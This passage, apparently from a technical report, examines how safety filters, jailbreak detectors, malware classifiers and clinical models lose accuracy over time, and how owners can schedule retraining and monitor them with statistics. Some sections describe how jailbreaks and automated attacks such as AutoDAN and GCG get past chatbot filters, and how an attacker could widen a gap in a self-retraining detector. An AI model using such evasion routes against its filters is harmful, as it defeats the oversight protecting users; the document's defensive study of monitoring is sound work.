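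In an invented example, the old driving software makes 1,000 dangerous proposals per million, 90% of a familiar kind and 10% of an unusual kind. The monitor misses 2% of the familiar ones and 30% of the unusual ones, so 48 get through. The new software makes only 500 dangerous proposals per million, but half are of the unusual kind, so 80 get through. The car is now more dangerous, even though the driving software has improved and the monitor hasn't changed.

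Changing a chatbot's model is less likely to affect a filter that reads only users' requests than one that reads the model's answers. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations is even more exposed, because retraining can change what those activations represent. Before releasing a new model, the owner can run logged situations through it and check how the old monitor responds to the results.

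Reusing evidence after a change requires good logs. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the version and inputs for every decision, so that analysts can later work out which decisions were right. This is difficult when the monitor intervenes. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would omit this distinction. They also show that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such data can be too optimistic.

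### Regression tests, and changes that end an interval at once

A *regression test* runs a new version on cases that earlier versions have processed. It can also supply the "no worse" figure. Suppose the old and new filters both process 10,000 logged dangerous requests. The new one blocks 60 that the old one missed, and misses 40 that the old one blocked. The net gain is 20, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{60 + 40} = 10$. If the assessor had no prior reason to think either version was better, this gives roughly 98% confidence that the new filter is no worse on requests like these.

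For an attacker, the same result means that 40 requests that used to fail now work. Like the replay of old conversations, the test also provides little evidence about very rare failures. If developers train on the test cases or repeatedly choose the candidate that scores best on them, the score gradually stops reflecting performance on new requests.

Under *R-BED*'s default rules, the response to a change depends on the change's size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed part. But a small change can have a large effect. Raising a filter's alarm threshold, for example, changes only one number but can let nearly everything through. A better basis for choosing the response is the reasons for believing that the change did no harm.

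| Change to a filter | Grounds for "no worse" | What happens to the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the alarm threshold, or add a second filter | Every new miss would also have been an old miss | It still counts for misses, but false alarms need a new test |
| Compress the model | The two versions' decisions can be compared | It counts, with an allowance for disagreements |
| Retrain or fine-tune the filter | A regression test on recent requests | The interval ends, and the record earns partial credit after the test |
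| Replace the model whose answers the filter reads | A replay of the new model's answers | The interval ends until the replay is done |
| Accept a new language or type of file | None | The interval ends for the new inputs |
| Unannounced change by the provider | None | The interval ends at once |

When an interval ends without warning, the safest choice is often to go back to the previous version while testers examine the new one. The previous version's record still applies if the requests have not changed much. A company that rents its model can go back only if the provider keeps the old version available.

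## Tests on dated data: how fast learned classifiers lose accuracy

How long an old test result stays useful depends on how quickly the requests change. A company that keeps an archive of dated requests can measure this without waiting for new ones. It trains a filter only on requests from before some past date, freezes it, and tests it on each later month in the archive. Running only January's requests overnight would not show how the filter performs on June's.

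### Why the order of the data matters

Many published tests of classifiers ignore dates. Researchers train on a random part of their data and test on the rest. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* how much this overstates the performance of Android malware detectors. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of nearly every family into the training data. The detector therefore trains on families that nobody had seen at the date the test is supposed to represent.

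They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which is their estimate of the share in real use. They scored each detector by its precision $P$ (the share of its alarms that are right) and its recall $R$ (the share of malware it catches), combined into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score is 1 only if both are perfect. Two well-known detectors did far worse when the test respected dates.

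| Detector | $F_1$ with random splits | $F_1$ when trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates, because otherwise a detector can score well just by telling new apps from old ones. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

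Breaking the last rule can hide the decay completely. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the data in the correct time order, but a detector that flagged every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues use the *area under time* (AUT). If $f_1, \dots, f_N$ are the scores in successive months, then

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2},$$

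which is the average height of the curve. Over 24 months, a neural network had the highest AUT at 0.64, ahead of DREBIN at 0.58. For the first few months, however, DREBIN did better, so an owner who can retrain every quarter might sensibly pick a different detector from one who can't.

Anyone choosing a reassessment interval needs the monthly scores, not just the AUT, because a detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3.

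### Twelve years of Android malware

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test on over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 for lack of data. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best initial detector missed 1.7% of malware from months in those two years that were held out of training, 51% of malware from 2016–17, and 64% of malware from 2018–25. Over the same period, its false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3% of harmless apps, so an owner who heard only complaints about false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

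$F_1$ dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–22, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute this pattern to changes in the apps, but malware was also scarce in their data for 2017 and from 2023 onwards. When malware is scarcer, precision falls, which lowers $F_1$ even if the detector misses the same share of malware. Some of the sharp drops may therefore come from the lower proportion of malware in the test data. The miss rate doesn't depend on that proportion, and it clearly rose by a large amount.

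Giving the detector more kinds of information helped only a little. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) added records of what each app does when it runs and a map of how its functions call each other. For one type of detector, the features read from an app's files gave an $F_1$ of 92% with no time gap, 40% after a short gap and 36% after a long one. The best combination of features gave 93%, 40% and 48% over the same gaps.

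*DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy in detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. Their miss rates rose sharply with age, and retraining once a year brought short-lived improvements at best.

### A chatbot filter and the attacks of 2023

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to the question about the company's filter. It studies *jailbreaks*, pieces of text that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The data covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, which came from a public collection of real conversations.

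About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums such as Reddit and Discord, and the researchers checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 from the archives of JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half the draws favoured those with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest tricks. The researchers then paired each jailbreak with a different harmful request.

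The votes are only a stand-in for use, because the website did not record how often people sent each jailbreak to a chatbot. The simulated attacks also come from just 76 texts. If the detector fails on a newly popular text, it may miss most copies of it, so a few texts could account for much of the rise in misses.

Piet and colleagues trained the detector, a small language model, on the first month of data, using labels that people had checked. They allowed it to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests by mistake. At that setting, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

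Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the new requests, and the next was trained on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. The retrained detectors caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the frozen detector. Retraining every week with human labels did no better. They think self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise nearly all the new ones.

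However, it needed a good starting point. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught. The two results columns use different false alarm rates and periods, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Retraining on its own labels | First month labelled by people (last month's results, 0.1% false alarms) | First week labelled by people (whole period, 0.3% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94.5% | 95.5% |
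| Weekly | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | – | 95.5% |

Monthly retraining worked as well as weekly when the detector started with a full month of labelled data. When it started with only a week, monthly retraining was hardly better than none, and the self-trained detector could not get down to 0.1% false alarms. With human labels throughout, even the detector that started with one week of data caught 99.6% when retrained every two months. How often a filter needs retraining therefore depends partly on who labels the new data.

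The test may also break the rule that training data must predate test data. Piet and colleagues built their detector on a version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Meta's training text may have included jailbreaks that circulated online throughout 2023. If so, the detector's underlying model had already seen attacks from the test period, and a filter in real use would lose accuracy faster than the test showed. Anyone who runs a dated test on a language model has to check when the underlying model was trained as well as the date of the examples added later.

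### From a decay curve to a date

Suppose the owner of such a filter will accept a miss rate of at most 2%. The simplest approach is to draw a straight line through the two measured points. If the miss rate starts at $m_0$ and rises by $b$ per month, it reaches the limit $m$ after

$$T = \frac{m - m_0}{b} = \frac{2 - 0.2}{(5.5 - 0.2)/9} \approx 3 \text{ months}.$$

If the limit applies to the average over the interval, as it does for the pipeline valve, the same line allows about six months.

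The published averages cast some doubt on the straight line. It implies an average miss rate of about 2.9% over the nine months, but the frozen detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period. One explanation is that the miss rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off. To see how much this matters, keep the same start and end points and let the miss rate after $t$ months be

$$0.2 + 5.3\left(\frac{t}{9}\right)^a.$$

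An average of 4.2% requires an $a$ of about 0.33, and the curve then reaches 2% after ten days.

Three months isn't a reliable estimate either, because the data are compatible with intervals from about ten days to five months. When Piet and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the average was uncertain by 2 percentage points either way. An average of 2.2% would put the crossing at nearly five months. The average may also give extra weight to months with more forum jailbreaks.

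The interval also depends on how many false alarms the owner tolerates. With a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month instead of 5.5%. On a service with a million ordinary requests a day, the higher rate would block 10,000 of them instead of 1,000. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen on one set of harmless requests may produce a different false-alarm rate when ordinary traffic changes.

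An owner with several years of data can repeat the test from many starting dates and record how long each frozen filter stays within the limit. If the times range from three weeks to eight months, the average is a poor choice of reassessment interval, because about half the filters would probably fail before it. The owner can instead choose an interval over which nearly all the past filters stayed within the limit, much as the FAA bases the life of an engine disc on an unusually weak disc.

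Each test month also needs enough attacks to measure the miss rate precisely. Piet and colleagues had about 390 jailbreaks a month. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would miss about eight of them, give or take three, so the measured rate could easily be 1.3% or 2.7% by chance. The uncertainty is larger when many of the attacks share the same text.

### Attacks that do not resemble the old ones

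Anyone who forecasts from a decay curve assumes that the future will change about as fast as the past. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two families of attack that were missing from the data, AutoDAN and GCG. Both use software to search for text that defeats a model's refusals. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers.

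A small number of such attacks would use up the whole allowance. If the filter misses 0.3% of familiar attacks and 90% of a new kind, and the new kind makes up only 2% of attacks, the overall miss rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.003 + 0.02 \times 0.90 \approx 0.021.$$

That is already over the 2% limit, and the earlier months' results would not have predicted when it would happen. GCG appeared in 2023, within the period of the data. The study left out automated attacks on the grounds that they are costly and less common than handwritten jailbreaks. It also left out attacks spread over several conversation turns and those written for a single harmful purpose.

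Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector, or at least do not design jailbreaks to get past it. This matters particularly for self-labelling, because any jailbreak the detector misses enters the next round of training labelled as an ordinary request. An attacker who finds a gap could send many variations through it, and retraining might then widen the gap, though the study did not test this.

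As a second line of defence, the researchers tested a monitor that checks what a jailbreak does rather than how it is worded. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, software removes the harmful request from the user's message and inserts ten others, one at a time. If the chatbot answers enough of these, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. But it missed 4.1% of the successful attacks in the main data, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor seems more useful for finding new examples for people to label than for replacing the detector.

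*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites the 2023 results as evidence of substantial decay and describes new attack strategies as a continuing challenge for filters.

### Clinical models, where nobody is attacking

Models that hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of some outcome go out of date, even though patients do not try to fool them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues, who built several models to predict kidney injury in hospital, using data on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. They tested the models on admissions up to 2012.

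The models stayed about equally good at ranking patients. Given one patient who developed a kidney injury and one who did not, they gave the first a higher risk about 75% of the time throughout. But their *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, deteriorated. Kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Later patients were also older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their medication was different.

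The same review reports a larger error for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, starting in 2001. That year, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* attributes the growing error to rapid improvements in patients' outcomes.

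The ratio of predicted to actual deaths rose from about 1.4 to 2.7. If a hospital could tolerate a ratio of 2, the straight-line method would give an interval of nearly five years, compared with three months for the jailbreak detector. The comparison is rough because the two limits measure different things, but it fits the idea that a model loses accuracy more slowly when nobody is trying to defeat it.

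A model can also cause its own drift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* notes that using a model changes the mix of patients and the link between their symptoms and outcomes. Suppose doctors treat everyone the model rates as high-risk, and the treatment works. Fewer of those patients then have heart attacks than it predicted, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk.

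Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, because an analyst can rescale the predicted risks without changing the order in which the model ranks patients. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists rescaling among several kinds of update and says that clinical teams usually avoid refitting the whole model. Recent data are often too scarce, and a model fitted only to them may fit their noise.

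The distinction is also useful for malware detectors. In the tests by Kamol and colleagues, the detector whose $F_1$ fell from 92% to 36% still ranked a malicious app above a harmless one about 84% of the time, down from 98%. Its ranking worsened far less than its $F_1$ did. Lowering the alarm threshold would have caught some of the missed malware but also caused more false alarms.

### Why some models age faster than others

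Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for decay across a wider range of uses. They trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pairing of model type and dataset, they simulated 20,000 releases. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the previous year's data, measured its error after a random delay, and divided that by its error at the time of training.

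Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models got worse gradually. Others stayed accurate for a year or so and then failed abruptly, a failure that a straight line drawn through the first year would not have predicted. In some cases the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between good and bad results grew. Errors also rose and fell with the seasons, especially in a weather model trained on only three months of data, so such a model can perform better at twelve months old than at six.

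Vela and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model of a given age still has less than twice its original error. Plotted against age, this chance forms a curve like the survival probability of a fuel pump, and an owner could read a reassessment interval from it in the same way. In the two examples they plotted, the curves differed a lot between types of model, and the chance was not always high even for young models.

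They call the decline "AI aging" and argue that it is caused more by the models than by the data. Their main evidence is that two models trained on the same data can age very differently. In one case, a neural network lost accuracy after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

This evidence shows that some models are more sensitive to change than others, not that a frozen model itself changes. The researchers excluded data with abrupt jumps in the quantity to be predicted, but slow changes remained, and these can be enough to reduce accuracy. For example, a random forest, one of the four model types, cannot predict a share price above the highest price in its training data. If the price climbs gradually for three years, the forecasts will get steadily worse even though the model stays the same. It still makes sense to compare how candidate models age, as well as how accurate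 they are when new, before choosing one.

We can infer little about filters from the 91% figure, because all the models in the study predicted numbers such as temperatures and delays. None was a language model or faced an attacker. Vela and colleagues give no numerical threshold for degradation, so the 91% may include declines too small to matter in practice.

### Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of errors

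Frequent retraining keeps the miss rate low, but it takes money and staff time. Suppose the miss rate rises by $b$ per month and each retraining brings it back to its starting value. If a retraining costs $c$, a miss costs $k$, and the filter receives $n$ dangerous requests a month, the monthly cost of retraining every $T$ months, plus the misses due to decay, is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{knbT}{2}, \quad \text{which is smallest when} \quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{knb}}.$$

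The best retraining interval can be calculated in the same way as the best time to restart a program that becomes more likely to crash as it runs. With 600 dangerous requests a month and a miss rate that rises in a straight line by 0.59 percentage points a month, the best interval is about 3.4 months if retraining costs $20,000 and a miss costs $1,000 (both invented figures). If a miss costs $100,000, it is ten days. For a filter that blocks requests about poisons, the result depends mostly on the price assigned to a miss. Few people would agree on that price, so it may be easier to agree on a maximum miss rate.

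Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the problem more generally, without assuming a straight line. They derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let $H$ be the number of periods in the plan, $\alpha$ the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and $L$ the most that training on one period's newer data can change the error rate. The best number of retrainings is then at most

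$$H - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}.$$

With the figures above and each miss costing $1,000, $\alpha$ is 0.033 and $L$ is 0.0059, so no more than nine retrainings can be worthwhile in a year. The square-root formula suggests three or four. The limit is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether. If each retraining cost more than about $430,000, the limit would be below one, and retraining the filter that year would not be worthwhile.

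Regol and colleagues also propose forecasting how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be, and retraining when the forecast gain justifies the cost. On five real and two artificial datasets, this cost less overall than the methods they compared it with. Live drift alarms don't account for the cost of retraining and tend to trigger it far too often when it is expensive.

Labels can be the largest expense. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained the DREBIN detector every month with different numbers of human labels, choosing to label the apps whose classifications were least certain. They also cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day.

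| Apps labelled over two years | AUT | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 0.58 | 0 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 9 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 45 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 90 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 900 |

Nine days of work provided more than half the possible improvement, while labelling everything would take more than the full two years. This saving depends on people providing the labels. When Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector on only the half of the requests it was least certain about, using its own labels, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector is most likely to mislabel the cases it is uncertain about.

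*TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the malware study, reports that even frequent retraining does not guarantee steady performance. Vela and colleagues add that retraining can itself fail, for example when a model loses something it had learned earlier, and that healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided automating retraining for this reason.

A filter that its owner replaces every week builds up less of a record than one replaced every month, so the owner has to rely on evidence about the retraining procedure rather than about any one version. The weekly test by Piet and colleagues is such evidence because it followed one procedure through nearly forty successive detectors. A company could cite a similar test of its own for as long as it kept the same procedure and its attackers kept changing their methods slowly.

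## Monitoring in service: ending an interval when the data say so

Suppose tests on dated requests suggest that the filter needs reassessment every three months, and a new attack appears in the second week. The filter then runs for about eleven more weeks with a gap that nobody is looking for. Its owner could instead watch the filter's results as they come in and end the interval early if they get worse.

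A fixed reassessment date is easy to plan, and it works even if nobody can measure the filter's performance between tests. But a sudden fault goes undetected for half the interval on average, as with the pipeline valve, or three months if reassessments are six months apart. A trigger can reveal the fault sooner, but only if somebody measures the right thing and sets a sensible threshold. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) calls fixed schedules and fixed drift thresholds equally brittle, because a setting that suits one period can cause too many or too few retrainings in another.

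According to *When to Retrain* (2026), companies commonly retrain on a schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated rule works better. The paper also notes that after an alarm, the old model stays in use until its replacement is ready.

### What an owner can watch

| Signal | Example for the filter | How soon it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
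| Inputs | Share of requests written in code | At once | A change in which requests are dangerous |
| Model confidence | Spread of the filter's danger scores | At once | Mistakes the filter makes with high confidence |
| Confirmed errors | Misses that reviewers find | Days to months | Errors that nobody checks |
| Near misses | Requests that the filter passed and a second layer stopped | At once | Attacks that get past both layers |

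Hospitals often have to rely on the first two. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a live model at the Mayo Clinic that uses 126 inputs to estimate which hospital patients need palliative care. The model runs about 80,000 times a day. The team had no true answers to compare with its predictions, so they watched the predicted probabilities, the inputs, the share of missing values and the number of daily runs. One of four colleagues checked these every Monday and Thursday, which usually took five to ten minutes.

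The team published a sample of 14 errors from 2019 to 2023. Nearly all were faults in databases, servers or software updates. One was a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, which are blood tests for heart damage. The hospital had introduced a new laboratory code for the test, and the code was missing from the training data. The team fixed the problem without retraining by linking the new code to the old input.

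These are mostly hidden failures, the kind a proof test reveals. The checks caught broken data feeds but could not measure accuracy without the true answers.

Monitoring many inputs also produces false alarms. The Mayo platform marks an input red if it differs from the training data at the 5% significance level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. The team therefore also ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them, so analysts can check the most influential ones first.

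### Drifting inputs and lost accuracy

A model's inputs can drift without making it less accurate. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model of hospitalisation risk to decide which patients nurses should follow up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, after the laboratory had switched to a different test kit that March. The drift kept growing, but the model gave this test little weight. After 18 months, the change would have moved the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

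Drift can even make a filter less likely to fail. If the share of coded requests falls from 5% to 1%, the invented filter's probability of failure on demand (pfd) drops from 0.0295 to 0.0139. An alarm that responds to any change in the inputs would go off even though the pfd had fallen.

A model can also lose accuracy while its inputs stay the same. When someone publishes a way to misuse an ordinary solvent, some answers about it become dangerous, but no statistic about the questions changes. The overall failure probability is $\sum_i w_i f_i$, and input monitoring tracks only the shares $w_i$, not the error rates $f_i$.

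Model confidence has a similar weakness. If attackers disguise a harmful request so well that the filter scores it as low as a cooking question, the distribution of scores hardly changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* distinguishes monitoring inputs from monitoring the difference between a model's output and the correct answer. Only the second measures accuracy, and it requires someone to determine the correct answer.

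### A cumulative sum alarm

Suppose reviewers confirm 50 dangerous requests a week and check how many the filter missed. At its usual miss rate of 2%, they expect one miss a week. The owner wants to know if the rate rises to 4%, or two misses a week. Single weeks vary too much to show this, so the owner keeps a running score called a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Each week, add the number of misses and subtract 1.5, which is halfway between the one miss expected in a normal week and the two expected after the rise.
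3. If the result is below zero, reset it to zero. Otherwise a long run of good weeks could hide a later decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 4.

If $x_t$ is the number of misses in week $t$, the score is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 1.5).$$

Here is an invented run of seven weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
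| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 (alarm) |

While the miss rate stays at 2%, this alarm goes off by mistake about once every 130 weeks on average. If the rate jumps when the score is zero, the alarm takes about seven and a half weeks to go off for a jump to 4% and less than two weeks for a jump to 10%. A lower threshold would shorten these delays but cause more false alarms.

### How long detection takes

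No choice of threshold removes the delay, because the evidence arrives slowly. Suppose the owner runs one ordinary test to tell a miss rate $p_1$ of 4% from the usual $p_0$ of 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of confirmed dangerous requests needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 390.$$

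At 50 a week, that takes about eight weeks. If the filter receives 140 dangerous requests a week in total, it misses about 44 of them over those eight weeks, 22 more than at the old rate. The ordinary test takes eight weeks even if the filter has collapsed completely, whereas the cumulative sum responds sooner to a large change.

A better filter is harder to monitor because its misses are rarer. Distinguishing a miss rate of 0.4% from one of 0.2% takes about 4,000 confirmed requests, or 80 weeks at 50 requests a week.

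Some owners have far fewer cases. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese hospital's classifier for antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The monitoring program raises an alert if, among other things, the classifier catches less than 55% of resistant samples. In a monitoring run on samples from January to July 2026, it caught about 64%, but there were only 75 resistant samples, or about 11 a month. If the laboratory judged the classifier on one month's resistant samples, an unchanged classifier would fall below 55% more than a third of the time.

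### Google's virtual-machine model

Monitoring is much easier when the right answers arrive without extra work. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in Google's data centres that predicts how long each virtual machine (a rented computer that exists only in software) will keep running. Google uses the predictions to decide which virtual machines should share a physical machine. The main test is whether the model can tell which virtual machines will run for more than seven days, and Google knows the answer within seven days of each start.

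The model's accuracy stayed stable for several months after release, but keeping it high required retraining about once a month. Ling and colleagues attribute the decline to new kinds of work from customers and changes in how existing work behaved. Google updates the model together with the scheduling software, which allows updates as often as once a week.

The scheduler can also correct a mistake before it does much damage, because it updates its prediction of each virtual machine's remaining life while the machine runs. The $F_1$ score for identifying long-lived machines was 0.8 at the start and rose above 0.9 once they had run for 40% of their lives. A wrong prediction wastes some computing capacity, but the next one can correct it, whereas a filter can't take back a dangerous answer that a user has already read.

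### Why a safety layer's errors are hard to see

Users rarely report a filter's misses, so the owner has to look for them. Suppose the filter passes a million requests a day, including 3% of the 20 dangerous ones it receives, or 0.6 misses a day on average. A team that reads 1,000 of these passed requests a day, chosen at random, would find one miss about every four and a half years.

Reviewers can find more missed dangerous requests by reading those that the filter only just let through. This sample leaves out dangerous requests that the filter rated as clearly harmless, which may be the most important. A second layer that works differently can help estimate the filter's miss rate. If it flags 200 dangerous requests, whether or not the filter blocked them, and the filter missed 10 of those, the estimated miss rate is 5%. This estimate is too low if attacks that get past the filter also tend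 to get past the second layer.

A successful intervention also removes the evidence of whether it was needed, just as treatment can make a heart-attack model look too pessimistic. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers this problem for a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. It contrasts monitoring to estimate how performance changes with monitoring to limit how long people are exposed to a faulty model.

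*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts the cumulative sum to this problem. The method controls false alarms if recorded patient data account for who gets treated, or if the bias from selective treatment stays constant over time. It can rely on patients who received only standard care, but it works best when doctors' treatment decisions do not hide the cases where the model has got worse. If doctors treat nearly everyone in the group where the model is failing, hardly any patients remain in whom the failure can be detected.

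For a chatbot, the owner can recover some of the missing outcomes by sending blocked requests to an isolated copy, where a reviewer can judge the answers without any user seeing them. This shows which blocks were necessary, but it cannot find the requests that the filter should have blocked and instead passed, because only blocked requests are sent to the copy.

### Judging the log of a vehicle's safety monitor

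Salako and Muhammad explain how to judge such decisions for the monitor that can override a car's driving software. Analysts first set a rule, independent of the monitor's own score, for when an intervention is right, for example when the proposed path would break a stated safety condition. If the monitor allowed the movement, they can usually apply the rule to what happened next. If it intervened, they have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, using data recorded just before the intervention, and the simulation may be wrong.

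Salako and Muhammad then group the decisions by conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres a second with one software version. They ask what an assessor loses by using a less detailed log that gives only the total number of failures in each group.

Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst case only within the uncertainty that the assessor has included in the calculation, so it does not make up for the missing detail.

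A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. An assessor is 90% sure that a monitor is good, meaning that it makes one error of any kind in 10,000 decisions. Otherwise it is bad and makes one in 1,000. The log shows one failure in 1,000 decisions. A good monitor produces such a log with probability 0.0905 and a bad one with probability 0.368, so the assessor's confidence that it is good becomes

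$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0905}{0.9 \times 0.0905 + 0.1 \times 0.368} \approx 69\%.$$

After another 9,000 decisions without a failure, confidence is above 99.9%.

Suppose the log also shows that the failure was a miss. The assessor has specified how often a good monitor fails, but not how its failures divide between misses and false alarms. A good monitor might therefore make only false alarms, and such a monitor could not have produced this miss. The lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs is then zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. The less detailed log gave a higher confidence, even though the assessor used the worst case both times.

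Salako and Muhammad prove this in general and calculate how large the effect can be. In their example, an assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without an error, then makes one. The table shows how many further decisions without an error would restore the assessor's earlier confidence.

| What the assessor knows | Further error-free decisions needed |
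|---|---|
| An error occurred, type unknown | About 10 billion |
| The type of error, and that each type has at least a tiny probability | About 10 trillion |
| The type of error, and only that errors of some type must occur | No number is enough |

If no errors have occurred, missing detail about types makes no difference.

The zero in the last case may seem absurd, since hardly anyone believes that a good monitor never misses. An assessor can include that belief in the calculation by setting a small minimum probability for each type of error, citing similar detectors, all of which miss some pedestrians. Surprisingly, ruling out perfection in this way can restore confidence. If the log does not record the types of error, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible split of the failures and use the lowest result.

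These numbers are illustrative and far beyond what most companies could test. At ten decisions a second, one car would need more than 30,000 years to make 10 trillion decisions. The method also assumes that analysts have judged every decision correctly, and its results hold only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions. Even so, from the first day, a filter's log should record false alarms and misses separately, which takes little effort.

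### Safety performance indicators

An alarm is more useful if people know in advance which claim it undermines. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, provides for *safety performance indicators* (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to one claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt. *Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. *Leading* indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give earlier warning but are less closely tied to harm.

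Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use these indicators to update confidence in a claim while the system runs. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After $r$ good observations and $s$ bad ones,

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

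The example is a camera system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.96 in the claim that it performs well. In use, the indicator evaluates ten video frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the system misses at least half the cones.

The method updates belief in the claim in two steps after each group of ten frames. It first adds the new observations to the old ones, so that good results slowly raise belief. It then moves a share of belief to disbelief as a penalty for any violations. If that share equals the indicator's disbelief, one bad frame in ten gives the indicator a disbelief of 1/12 and lowers belief in the claim from 0.96 to 0.88. Counting the bad frame without a penalty would hardly have changed belief. After the penalty, it would take about 360 groups of frames without a violation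 for belief to return to 0.95.

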